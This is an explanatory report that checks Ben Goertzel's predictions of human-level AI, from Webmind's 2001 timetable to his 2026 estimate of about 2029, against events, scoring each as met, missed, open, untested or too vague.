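# Ben Goertzel's predictions of human-level AI, checked against events

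## Who Ben Goertzel is and how his forecasts can be scored

Ben Goertzel, born in 1966, is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thinking. He has spent most of his career trying to build such a system, and since at least 2001 he has publicly predicted when one will exist. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he estimated that AGI would arrive in about 2029, but said it might come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032.

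### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics, not computer science, because AI research at the time bored him. He told Shapira that it was confined to rule-based expert systems. In the 1990s he wrote several books that treated the mind as a self-organising collection of patterns, and he tried to program systems of that kind, without practical result. He suspected that the systems were too small. The internet offered a way to make them bigger, and in 1997 he and some friends founded Webmind Inc. to run large numbers of pattern-recognising programs across many machines. According to *Webmind* (Goertzel 2001), an essay he wrote just after the company failed, the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at its peak.

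The next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept Webmind's theory but changed the engineering. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Novamente's centre as a single store of knowledge called the Atomspace, a network in which one link can join several items at once or join other links. Separate processes for logical reasoning, evolving small programs and allocating attention all worked on this store. In 2008 the team released large parts of the code as open source under the name OpenCog. OpenCog was hard to scale and ran far slower than modern neural-network software, and around 2020 some of its developers began to consider rebuilding it almost from scratch. The result is Hyperon, Goertzel's present design.

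Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT and Claude, are only a supporting part of this plan. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an early 2024 interview with John Koetsier, Goertzel guessed that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, might make up 20% of an AGI's final architecture. He expected logic systems to supply reliable multi-step reasoning and evolutionary methods to supply more of the creativity.

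The name AGI dates from the Novamente years. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. According to his article *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used it in a 1997 article. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel gives the year as 2005, but its copyright date is 2007). A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to a conference on AGI that has met every year since 2008. Goertzel chairs the AGI Society, which runs the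 conference.

He is also chief executive of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network. The network is meant to coordinate many different AI agents in one larger adaptive system, according to the talk abstract in *Ben Goertzel*, from CIIRC, a research institute in Prague. The Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*, a biographical page from 2019, also lists him as chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Sophia.

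These roles matter when weighing Goertzel's predictions. He raises money for AGI projects and hires people to work on them, and he told Shapira that he expects to reach AGI before the big technology companies or the Chinese government do. Many of his forecasts are therefore also statements about his own prospects, which is a reason to read their wording closely but does not make any of them wrong.

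### What he means by AGI

In the 2001 essay, Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", a formula he had settled on about ten years earlier. By this definition, intelligence depends only on a system's behaviour, not on how it works inside or whether it resembles people. He considered the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in typed conversation, useless for guiding practical development. He also had no IQ test for Webmind, and thought nobody could begin to design one until many intelligent programs of the same type existed.

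The formula has no threshold in it: nothing fixes how complex the goals must be. Goertzel filled the gap with a list of what he expected version 1.0 of Webmind to do. It would

- converse with people in simple English;
- learn the preferences of people and of other AI systems, and supply information to match;
- exchange knowledge with other AI programs in a language of their own;
- write up its own inferences and discoveries;
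- report on its own state and tune its own settings;
- predict economic, financial, political and consumer data from numbers and news.

Goertzel thought these goals were complex enough for the program to count as intelligent, though he called this "a subjective decision". He expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", and a version competitive with people to follow perhaps a couple of years later. So in 2001, a program could be a real AI in Goertzel's sense and still be much less intelligent than a person.

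The book on AGI made the comparison with people more central. IBM's explainer on AGI quotes the book's description of a system that solves general problems "in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can. Goertzel later concluded that general intelligence may have many dimensions and doesn't need a crisp definition. In a 2023 talk, reproduced in a paper he wrote with colleagues, he credits this change of view to David Weinbaum, whose doctoral thesis treats intelligence as a self-organising process in which goals come and go. The paper also describes the human level as a somewhat arbitrary point on the way to more capable systems.

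A forecast needs a specific milestone to be scored against, and Goertzel gave a demanding one in 2024. He told Koetsier that AGI could mean machines with "the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day", and predicted that such machines were three to eight years away.

This standard is much harder than the one from 2001 because it is broader and compares the machine with a person, one who is well above average and performing at their peak. A present-day chatbot with web access and some stored memory can do most of what Goertzel listed for Webmind 1.0, and its English is much better than the simple English he listed. Yet in the 2026 debate with Shapira, he described LLMs as poor at creativity, several kinds of memory and grounding their reasoning in observed reality. He told Koetsier that machines might make 80 to 95% of human jobs obsolete without being AGI, since most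 paid work repeats what somebody has done before. He wants an AGI to be able to "imagine and pivot and learn wild new things".

The 2024 wording is also stricter than the everyday sense of "human-level AGI", which is an AI at least on a par with a capable person. A machine that matched a competent accountant or nurse in all their thinking would be human-level in the everyday sense but would fail the 2024 test of the very smart human on a good day. Each forecast therefore has to be judged by the standard Goertzel was using when he made it. Applying the 2024 standard to a 2001 forecast would be unfair to him, and the reverse would be too generous.

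Goertzel's forecasts have to be scored by interpreting their wording, because "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The AGI Society, Goertzel's own organisation, published the paper after two industry leaders said that AGI was here. The Society compared OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to current benchmarks, many of which measure quite different things.

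### How to score a forecast

Scoring a statement starts with establishing when Goertzel made it, what event it concerns, whether it depends on a condition, and how confident he said he was. The date is easy to get wrong because interviews appear weeks after the conversation and books can take years. Goertzel was already looking for a title for the AGI collection in about 2002, so anyone who dated a forecast in it by the copyright page could give him up to five extra years for it to come true.

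The date and wording of a forecast give its horizon (the number of years between the statement and the predicted event) and its target date (the calendar year or years in which the event is due). A forecast of "three to eight years" made in early 2024 has a target date of 2027 to 2032, and it can't be marked wrong until its last year is over. Headlines are a poor guide to target dates because they tend to keep only the earliest year. When Goertzel gave the same estimate at a summit a little later, Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* gave the full range in the article but only 2027 in the title. The title also replaced human-level AI with the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI makes technical change too fast for people to follow.

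What counts against a forecast depends on how confident the forecaster said he was. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, Goertzel calls a breakthrough to human-level AGI during 2026 "possible, not probable" and gives 2027–28 as his best guess. A 2026 without AGI would not refute him, because he thought that outcome likely. If he had attached percentages to his dates, one could compute a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A phrase such as "my best guess" gives no probability to score, so a forecast worded that way can only be judged qualitatively.

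There are five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The event happened by the target date |
| Missed | The target date passed without the event, and the condition, if there was one, held |
| Open | The event has not happened, and the target date has not yet passed |
| Untested | The forecast had a condition, and the condition never came about |
| Too vague | The wording fixes no event that anyone could check, or no date |

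"Untested" is a fair score for a forecast whose conditions were not met, although it can look like an excuse. In April 2001 Goertzel qualified his timetable for Webmind with the words "assuming this funding is secured". If the money does not come, nobody tries the plan, and the absence of a thinking machine does not show whether the plan could have worked.

Bayes' rule puts the point exactly. Let H be the claim that the project would have succeeded with funding, and N the fact that no funding came. Then

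P(H | N) / P(not H | N) = [P(N | H) / P(N | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The first factor on the right measures how much N should change anyone's opinion of H. If funders turn down sound AGI plans about as often as unsound ones, the factor is close to 1 and opinion should stay the same. A critic can fairly reply that investors refuse bad plans more often than good ones, which would put the factor below 1 and mean that an unfunded plan may deserve slightly lower odds than before. But the effect is small if Goertzel is right about how investment works. He told Shapira that people put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself in a very practical way. No approach to AGI had done that by 2001.

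By the same reasoning, he earns no credit. In formal logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is automatically true, but anybody could have promised human-level AI by 2010 given a billion dollars, and without the money nobody could have proved them wrong. A forecaster whose forecasts all went untested would have shown no skill at forecasting AI. If he also expected, without saying so, that the money would arrive, he was wrong, but that is a separate prediction about investors.

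Conditions can also be too loose to check. When Shapira suggested that a talk from around 2007 had been about a decade early, Goertzel pointed to its title, in which he had forecast human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and said that humanity had not tried. That may be true, but the title didn't specify a budget or a number of researchers, so a forecaster can always decide afterwards that the effort fell short. A condition that specifies either is far more useful, because outsiders can tell whether it was met.

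### An example: August 2018

The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) quotes Goertzel from a conference in Prague: "I believe we are less than ten years from creating human-level AI." The article appeared in September, but the statement dates from August, since the AGI Society gives the conference dates as 22 to 25 August 2018.

The predicted event is the creation of human-level AI. Some people at the conference distinguished that from AGI proper and others did not. Here it has its ordinary sense of an AI on a par with a capable person. Goertzel said "we", apparently meaning the field, so it does not matter who builds it. An LLM from a large company would fulfill the forecast as well as Hyperon would, though it would count against his view of how to get there.

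This is an outright forecast, one that gives a date or a number of years with no condition attached. Just before it, Goertzel says, "If I'm right, then we already have the core algorithms that we need", but that "if" introduces his reason for the forecast and doesn't make it depend on funding or anybody's effort. He expresses his confidence with "I believe", which is firm but not a probability.

The forecast is for less than ten years, which makes the deadline August 2028. As of 6 December 2026, about twenty months remain. The verdict is open, unless one accepts recent claims that AGI has already arrived, in which case the forecast has been met. If August 2028 passes without a human-level system, the forecast will have missed.

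## Forecasts that assumed funding, 1997 to 2014

Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. That same month, Goertzel published an appeal for money to finish its thinking machine, along with a timetable. He wrote that with funding, his team could complete a first version in 9 to 24 months. This program would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from its experience. A version competitive with humans might follow within a couple of years of that release, and a dramatically smarter one a few years later.

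### Webmind's timetable

The dates below count from April 2001, as if the money had arrived at once, and take "a few" years to mean three.

| Step | How firmly he put it | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| First version | "we believe we can complete" it | January 2002 to April 2003 |
| Competitive with humans overall | "there may be" such a version | by 2004 or 2005 |
| Dramatically smarter than humans | "there will probably be" such a version | by 2007 or 2008 |

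He sounds surer of the last step than of reaching human level, even though human level has to come first. The wording makes sense only if "probably" means "probably, once a human-level version exists". He expected the program to take the last step by rewriting its own source code, and he allowed years rather than hours for that.

None of this happened, but the funding didn't arrive either, so the timetable remains untested. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel described Webmind's successor, Novamente, as "a kind of spare-time background project since 2001" (Goertzel, 2007).

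The years before the closure are more informative, because Goertzel had money then. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel 2001), his memoir of the company, dated 9 April, records several missed schedules. Seed money arrived in early 1998. Goertzel concedes that his team failed to build a thinking machine as quickly as planned, and the milestone he mentions is human-level conversation "after a year of work, in early 1999". During 1999 the modules for reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and the team thought real intelligence was very close. Then the growing complexity strained the code, and Goertzel had his Brazilian programmers rewrite the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 the team again believed it was close. Version 0.5, the first to run all the modules together, was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and its hundreds of interacting settings were very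 hard to tune.

The company missed the early-1999 milestone while it was paying its staff, though the money sometimes arrived only hours before payday. Goertzel argues that nobody could have gone faster, because research means running into dead ends and backing out of them. He wished he had secured five years of funding in 1998, which would have lasted until 2003, the latest date in his new estimate for version one.

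That estimate was less wild than it looks. He described the machine as "¾ finished". If three quarters had taken the company's three and a half years, the last quarter would take another 14 months at the same pace, well inside his range. But the fraction was doubtful, because the team had not yet got Webmind to learn language through its own experience, which was central to the design. Goertzel thought this might take "a few months". He was more optimistic because an engineer had just recoded the most critical parts of a 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines. That promised to make the system faster, but not necessarily able to think. In the 2007 talk, about six years after the "¾ finished" claim, he put Novamente at "maybe 40 percent" implemented, so by his own estimate he was further from finishing than before. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Novamente was a new program,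 written mostly in spare time.

### Ten years, "if we really, really try"

Goertzel's next forecast was the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, gave the date in its live coverage of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. It reported Goertzel telling the audience that he had given the talk in 2006 and now had seven years left. Ten years from 2006 and seven years from 2009 both end in 2016, which supports the 2006 date. Shapira remembered the talk from the 2007 summit, but Goertzel told Shapira that he gave several talks on this theme around then, so Shapira may have seen a later one.

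By 2026 Goertzel remembered the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years". The title in the 2009 report is bolder because it refers to a positive Singularity, which would go far beyond human-level AI and also turn out well for people.

The talk published in 2007 gives three more dates. Goertzel said "powerful AGI" could quite possibly arrive by 2020 with a concerted funding effort, though he admitted choosing that year partly because it "has a nice ring to it". He said copying the human brain would take until about 2040. Novamente might reach AGI in five years, so by 2011 or 2012, if it had enough funding "and everything went right". This last forecast is too vague to score, since any project succeeds if everything goes right.

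In 2009 Goertzel was still counting down to 2016. A 2010 essay reused the ten-year title, which, taken literally, moved the date to 2020. In 2014 a book of his essays used the same title, so a new reader could have taken the date to be 2024. The essay's date is fairer to use than the book's. No human-level AGI appeared by 2016, 2020 or 2024. Goertzel says the forecast's condition, that people try hard enough, wasn't met either. That would make the forecast untested, but he never said how much effort would have been enough.

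### Three million dollars a year

He did put a price on it in 2009. A summary of his interview with the writer Sander Olson, dated 8 June 2009 and copied into a reader's comment on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, gives three figures:

- an 80% chance of a "sentient AI" within 10 years, given proper funding;
- $3 million a year as adequate funding;
- an 80% chance of AGI within 20 years even without it.

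These are the summary's words, and "sentient" may be a loose choice, since a machine could be generally intelligent without feeling anything.

This is the most useful of his early forecasts, because it has a date, a probability and a condition that outsiders can check. The unfunded half is in effect an unconditional forecast with a deadline of June 2029, and it is still unresolved. Its Brier score will be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good, if AGI arrives in time, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

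The funded half of the forecast, which expired in June 2019, implied that $30 million spread over a decade could bring AGI forward by about ten years. It is best judged untested, because Goertzel's projects do not seem to have had that kind of money at the time. In the 2007 talk he said that Novamente had only recently got three people working on it full time. The company earned money by adapting parts of the system for customers such as the National Institutes of Health and a US Army intelligence command, but none of them wanted to pay for general intelligence. In 2011 his open-source project, OpenCog, was raising money to hire staff for computer vision and language processing, according to its *Roadmap* for 2011 and 2012. SingularityNET launched its token in 2017, eight years into the forecast's ten, and has paid developers from a reserve of tokens. The successor token had a market value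 of $541 million when Shapira interviewed Goertzel, but that was traders' valuation of all the tokens, not a research budget.

Webmind was the nearest thing to a trial of the funding condition, and it produced a system too slow to teach. At one point the company had 130 employees, about 60 of them in Brazil. It almost certainly spent more than $3 million in its best year, since that would have been only about $23,000 per employee. Part of the money went on products for predicting markets and sorting documents, but even the AI team of 50 would have used up $3 million at $60,000 each. Spending at that level lasted a year or two rather than ten, however, and Goertzel could say that he had a better design by 2009.

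The 2011–2012 roadmap was clearer about its funding conditions. OpenCog's developers thought they could reach most of its milestones with the money they had, and they marked the ones that depended on the fundraising drive, so outsiders could tell a missed milestone from an unfunded one. A longer timetable on the project's website had the entry "2019-2021: Full-On Human Level AGI". That forecast was wrong if it was unconditional, but untested if it depended on new money, as the vision and language milestones did. In a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu started from the admission that complex architectures aimed at AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested".

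### What other AGI researchers expected

In March 2009, three months before the Olson interview, Goertzel helped to survey his own community on the same question. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the answers of 21 participants at AGI-09, the AGI conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and seventeen of the 21 were actively working on AI. They estimated when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a child in third grade (aged about eight), do Nobel-quality science and surpass humans. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90% confident it would be reached. They then answered again on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

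For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts. The imagined $100 billion moved the dates by only a few years. (A typo meant that some people considered $1 billion instead.)

Goertzel was far more optimistic than the typical respondent. He gave an 80% chance by 2019 with $3 million a year. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance by 2020 of a machine that could pass as human in conversation, and thought that over 30,000 times as much money would make little difference. The milestones aren't identical, but that hardly explains such a large gap. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI.

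Their reasons for doubting that money would help were mixed. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, which money can't produce on demand. Some feared that a flood of funding would turn scholars into administrators or help a dominant school suppress its rivals. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full write-up, adds that the doubts were strongest about money concentrated on a few approaches. Several respondents preferred modest grants to many different groups. That preference fits Goertzel's $3 million plan quite well, since he was asking for a modest grant for one such group, but it fits poorly with the idea that humanity as a whole had to try harder.

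One respondent pointed out that a machine might pass the third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a child, a possibility that matters more now than it did then.

### Whether humanity tried

Goertzel defends the talk by saying that humanity did not really try. He told Shapira in June 2026 that the people who control resources began trying only after ChatGPT startled them. Trillion-dollar companies are now working on AGI, and governments have policies for it.

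Goertzel did not invent the funding condition afterwards. A reporter for The New Atlantis mentioned it in 2009, with a sarcastic "Darn". Goertzel is also right that the world spent very little on AGI in 2006.

But the defence does not fit well with the Olson interview. If $3 million a year was enough for an 80% chance, one wealthy backer would have been enough, without an effort by the whole species, and today's trillion-dollar companies do not show what was missing. If the job needed effort on their scale, the $3 million figure was too low by several orders of magnitude. Goertzel could hold that a good design needs far less money than a poor one, but the forecast would then depend on using his design, which is a different claim from the one in the title.

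In 2010, DeepMind set out to build AGI. After Google bought it in 2014, it had far more than $3 million a year to spend, but it had not built AGI by 2016 or 2019.

Shapira asked how the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 forecast human-level AI by 2029, had known that people would try just the right amount. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already included people's habit of waiting for practical proof before they invest heavily. By that reasoning, Goertzel should have seen in 2006 that nobody was likely to really, really try. He told Shapira that his point at the time had been that "we should be really trying", so it is probably fairest to read the talk as more of a plea than a prediction.

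If one accepts his account, the condition of serious effort has held since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Ten years from then is late 2032, the last year in his current range. Success by then would support the idea that ten years of serious effort is about enough, but it would not show that ten years would have been enough in 2006, with the computers of the time.

### The route he expected

In 2010 Goertzel expected a small, dedicated team to make the breakthrough, and he had little hope for neural networks. Most of the AGI-09 respondents also favoured designs that integrate many methods. Progress since then has come mainly from very large neural networks, which companies with large budgets trained on vast amounts of text.

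Webmind had tried a small version of that idea. Its developers wanted the system to learn language only by extracting patterns from texts, and when this worked badly they turned to databases of explicit rules written by linguists. In his 2001 overview of competitors, Goertzel dismissed a small Israeli company partly because it relied on statistical learning for language "rather than on deep cognition". His conclusion was reasonable given his own experiments, but it led him away from the approach that later worked in large language models, which learn statistically on a scale that nobody could have attempted in 2001.

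This weakens the "we did not try" defence more than anything in the survey does. Goertzel wrote in 2001 that hardware had just become "barely adequate" for a complete AI system. If what was missing was computing power on today's scale, a well-funded team of programmers in 2006 could not have supplied it. He answers that people could also have built better chips sooner had they tried, and that language models still need other methods around them. He concedes that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI would acquire its abilities.

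### Forecasts as fundraising

These forecasts often came with a request for money. The 2001 timetable assumed funding that Goertzel was then seeking. He ended his 2009 summit talk with an appeal for money and C++ programmers. In the Olson interview, he named a price. Earlier, in a paper that presented Webmind to businesses, he had called it "the first unified computational mind". A fundraiser would choose a short timetable and a low price whether or not he believed in them, so the forecasts are weak evidence about AGI.

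Goertzel and colleagues used this kind of reasoning themselves when they argued that the AGI-09 respondents were very likely sincere in doubting the value of massive funding, because the respondents would have received the money. By the same reasoning, a claim that money would make the difference is less credible when it comes from somebody who needs money.

Goertzel's memoir contains good evidence that his forecasts were sincere. In early 1999 Webmind's founders expected revenue soon, so they tried to persuade their investors to put in less money than the investors were offering. They wouldn't have done that if they had invented the schedule to attract cash. After the company collapsed, Goertzel published the missed schedules himself and went on working without pay alongside a few dozen of his former staff. He also wrote that he was "at serious risk of becoming the Charles Babbage of AI",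 after the Victorian inventor who designed a computer but never managed to build it.

So he probably believed his dates, contrary to the charge of salesmanship. But his belief doesn't make them more reliable, because the schedules he and his team believed in private also slipped.

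## Forecasts that named a date outright, 2018 to 2026

These eight forecasts were not conditional on funding, so Goertzel could not blame a miss on lack of money or effort. None has reached its final deadline. Seven are open, and one is too vague to score.

| Made | Wording | Horizon | Target date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | "less than ten years" | under 10 years | by August 2028 | Open |
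| Early 2024 | "three to eight years" | 3 to 8 years | 2027 to 2032 | Open |
| 1 March 2024 | 2029 or 2030 likeliest, 2027 possible | about 6 years | 2029 or 2030, within a range of 2027 to 2032 | Open |
| Autumn 2024 | "three to five years" | 3 to 5 years | late 2027 to late 2029 | Open |
| 2025 | "1 to 3 years" | 1 to 3 years | 2026 to 2028 | Open |
| Early 2026 | best guess of 2027–28 | 1 to 2 years | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
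| February 2026 | "a couple more years" of human advantage | about 2 years | early 2028 | Too vague |
| May 2026 | about 2029, perhaps 2027, perhaps 2032 | about 3 years | 2029, within a range of 2027 to 2032 | Open |

### Statements that need careful reading

Goertzel also named an exact day at the 2018 conference in Prague, where some participants ended the event by giving dates for human-level AI in a lightning round, almost entirely for fun. He chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay human-level AI until then "just to have a great birthday party". According to the World Economic Forum article, some of the answers were jokes and others were total guesses. Goertzel's was a joke and doesn't count as a forecast, although the date is now only two days away.

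Goertzel's two statements from early 2024 are the same forecast. He gave Koetsier the range of three to eight years shortly before a summit in Panama City, then repeated it there on 1 March and added the years he thought most likely. Live Science quotes him calling the range "quite plausible" and saying "nobody has a solid knowledge of when we're going to get there".

By the autumn he had narrowed the range, and in TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad* he expected human-level AGI in three to five years. He did not rule out a breakthrough in one or two years, but he did not expect one that soon. Two years have since passed, and he was right about that unless one accepts the recent claims that AGI has arrived.

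The evidence for 2025 is the weakest. *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined ‘AGI’*, Wilser's notes to a podcast episode, summarises Goertzel as predicting that AGI "could arrive within just 1 to 3 years". The wording is the host's, and "could" is much weaker than "will". The notes also list "2029?", a date outside that range, as one the two men discussed.

In February 2026, Goertzel said at a cryptocurrency conference in Hong Kong that people were still better at "the imaginative leap to understand the unknown" and should enjoy that "for a couple more years", according to CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (2026). He was discussing whether machines could match people at long-term market strategy, so he may not have been talking about AGI. The headline presented his remark as a two-year countdown, but he named no test for when machines had become better at such leaps, so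 nobody could check the claim in 2028.

The last forecast comes from the debate with Shapira, which dates from May 2026, not June. Shapira recapped it in a livestream of 22 May, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, as the episode that had opened that week. In the debate, Goertzel endorsed Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 rather than presenting it as a new calculation. Shapira asked whether it was still a pretty good estimate for "true AGI", and Goertzel answered "Yes".

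### How the target dates have moved

Critics of AI forecasts often complain that AGI is always the same number of years away. Goertzel's record allows a simple test. Let t be the date on which he makes a forecast and T the date he gives for AGI. The rate at which his target drifts between two forecasts is

r = (T₂ − T₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

A forecaster who keeps the same date has r = 0, and his horizon shrinks by one year every year. If r = 1, the predicted date moves one year later every year, so the horizon stays the same length.

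| Period | Years elapsed | Movement of the target | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to August 2018 | 12 | 2016 to 2028: 12 years later | 1.0 |
| August 2018 to March 2024 | 5.5 | latest date, August 2028 to early 2032: 3.5 years later | 0.6 |
| March 2024 to May 2026 | 2.2 | likeliest date, end of 2029 to mid-2029: half a year earlier | −0.2 |

The complaint fits the first period exactly, but not the period since early 2024. Goertzel's forecast date has gone from nearly six years away to about three, and the ranges he gave Koetsier and Shapira both run from 2027 to 2032.

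The first row is a little unfair to him, because it compares a forecast that assumed effort with an unconditional one. The unfunded half of his 2009 forecast to Olson, 80% by June 2029, was also unconditional, so his unconditional dates have stayed close to 2029 for 17 years. They have slipped somewhat, because 2029 is now his central estimate, and an 80% chance by 2029 implies an earlier one. The dates that kept moving later were mainly his conditional ones.

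Two years of steady dates is also not much evidence, since Goertzel kept to 2016 for three years before he reused the ten-year title in 2010. His best guess moved from 2027–28 at the start of 2026 to 2029 by May. That probably reflects the looseness of interviews more than new evidence, but a shift of a year or more within a few months shows that the single years he names are not precise.

The Prague forecast now looks doubtful by Goertzel's own estimates. Its deadline is August 2028, which is earlier than the years he called most likely in Panama and the year he gave Shapira. Those later dates may partly reflect the stricter definition of AGI he used in 2024. The Prague forecast still has a good chance only by his best guess from early 2026.

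These forecasts overlap so much that they amount to one opinion stated several times with different margins. If AGI arrives in the middle of 2028, all seven open forecasts will come true. If it arrives in 2031, only the three with ranges running to 2032 will. It would then be fairer to say that Goertzel had the right decade and was usually a few years early than to cite only the three hits, as he could, or only the four misses, as a critic could.

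### His reasons for the dates

In Panama, Goertzel offered "three lines of converging evidence": Kurzweil's projections, the progress of LLMs and his own Hyperon project.

Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power and concluded that by 2029 an ordinary desktop machine or server would have roughly the capability of a human brain. He then assumed that the software would catch up. His 2005 book put the next stage, in which people and computers essentially merge, at about 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Goertzel repeated the hardware forecast in Panama, where IFLScience quotes him as saying that an individual computer would have about the computing power of a brain "by 2029, 2030".

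This argument doesn't depend on Goertzel's work, and it is the only one of the three that produces a date. Its weak point is the second step. In 2001, Goertzel thought the hardware was barely adequate. If he was right, a lack of computing power was not what held AGI back over the next two decades, and the growth of computing power can't show when someone will find the missing ideas. If he was wrong, he badly underestimated how much computing power a mind needs, and he could be making the same mistake about 2029.

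The progress of LLMs is also independent of his work, but he uses it indirectly. He doesn't think bigger LLMs will become AGI. He told Koetsier that they could speed up its creation by teaching early AGI systems and helping them decide what to pay attention to. He also said that ChatGPT's success had made it much easier for people working on logic and evolutionary methods to raise money. This supports the view that AGI is closer than it was, but doesn't show how close. If a scaled-up LLM reached human level in 2029, Goertzel's date would be right even though his theory was wrong.

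Only the argument from Hyperon rests on Goertzel's judgement of his own project. The design may be good, but outsiders have little reason to treat his confidence in it as separate evidence, since he was just as hopeful about Webmind.

Without Hyperon, the case for a date around 2029 is mostly Kurzweil's, so Goertzel's agreement with him adds little independent support. Goertzel is fairly open about relying on Kurzweil. He told TechRadar that his own estimate of three to five years was "around the same as" Kurzweil's, and he praised Kurzweil to Shapira for gathering the data and being guided by it.

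Kurzweil expected 16 years between human-level AI and the Singularity, but Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI would become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and vastly superhuman one or two years after that. He reasons that such a system could rewrite its own software to use its existing hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently. He thinks the main thing that could slow this down is that a sensible AGI might be cautious about altering its own mind. In 2024 he had said only that the jump could take "a few years". If human-level AGI arrived in 2029, his newer figures would put vastly superhuman AI in the early 2030s. The forecast can't be tested until someone builds a human-level AGI.

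### Steven Novella's objection

Six days after the Panama talk, the neurologist and sceptic Steven Novella replied in The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). Writing as a non-expert who follows the field closely, he called Goertzel's forecast of three to eight years much too optimistic and suggested 20 to 30 years, or 2044 to 2054.

Novella thought Goertzel's first two lines of evidence, Kurzweil's curves and the rise of LLMs, failed because both depended on fast growth continuing, and many technologies stall. Airliners are no faster than they were 50 years ago, and the hydrogen economy expected two decades ago never came. He thought Hyperon's approach of joining many specialised systems was viable and roughly how the brain works. But nobody knew whether AGI would emerge from such a combination or whether the result would be "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". He also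 doubted that an AGI could become superintelligent just by improving its code, since hardware and training data would limit it too.

Novella singled out Goertzel's concession that AGI might turn out to need a "quantum computer with a million qubits or something", calling it "a pretty damning admission". That seems too harsh, because any honest forecaster should be able to imagine being wrong. But Novella had noticed a real gap in the forecast. If AGI might need a machine that nobody knows how to build, the forecast should allow some chance that it arrives well after 2032, and Goertzel never said how large that chance was.

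Less than three years later, the argument about stalling looks weak. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected AI to advance more slowly. "Narrow" is also a poor description of current systems. In the same week as Goertzel's debate with Shapira, an OpenAI model disproved a central, 80-year-old conjecture in discrete geometry. Growth can still stall later, so Novella's general point stands, but anyone who relied on it in 2024 would have been misled about the next two years.

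Novella's doubts about Hyperon have held up better. The advances since 2024 have come mainly from LLMs and the software that companies have built around them, and are little evidence of whether Goertzel's combination of methods would work. Novella also guessed that when AGI did come, it would probably come quickly and surprise people. His own forecast of 2044 or later can't be settled before 2044 unless AGI arrives sooner and proves him wrong.

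### How other forecasters compare

In 2018 Goertzel was no longer the outlier he had been at the AGI conference in 2009. In a poll of people attending the Prague conference on human-level AI, 37% expected it within ten years, as he did. Another 28% thought it would take 20 years, and 2% thought it would never happen. The figures probably lean towards optimism, because the respondents had chosen to attend and one of the two companies that ran the poll was Goertzel's own SingularityNET. Among the speakers, Marek Rosa, who heads the other company, GoodAI, thought general AI could happen "any day", while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said it was maybe possible within 50 years.

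*How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. Experts and laypeople alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed, so expertise is little reason to trust a forecast in this field. Goertzel deserves some credit for forecasting shorter horizons than is typical. Few people will remember a 20-year forecast when it expires, whereas he has repeatedly named dates that he could expect to live to see.

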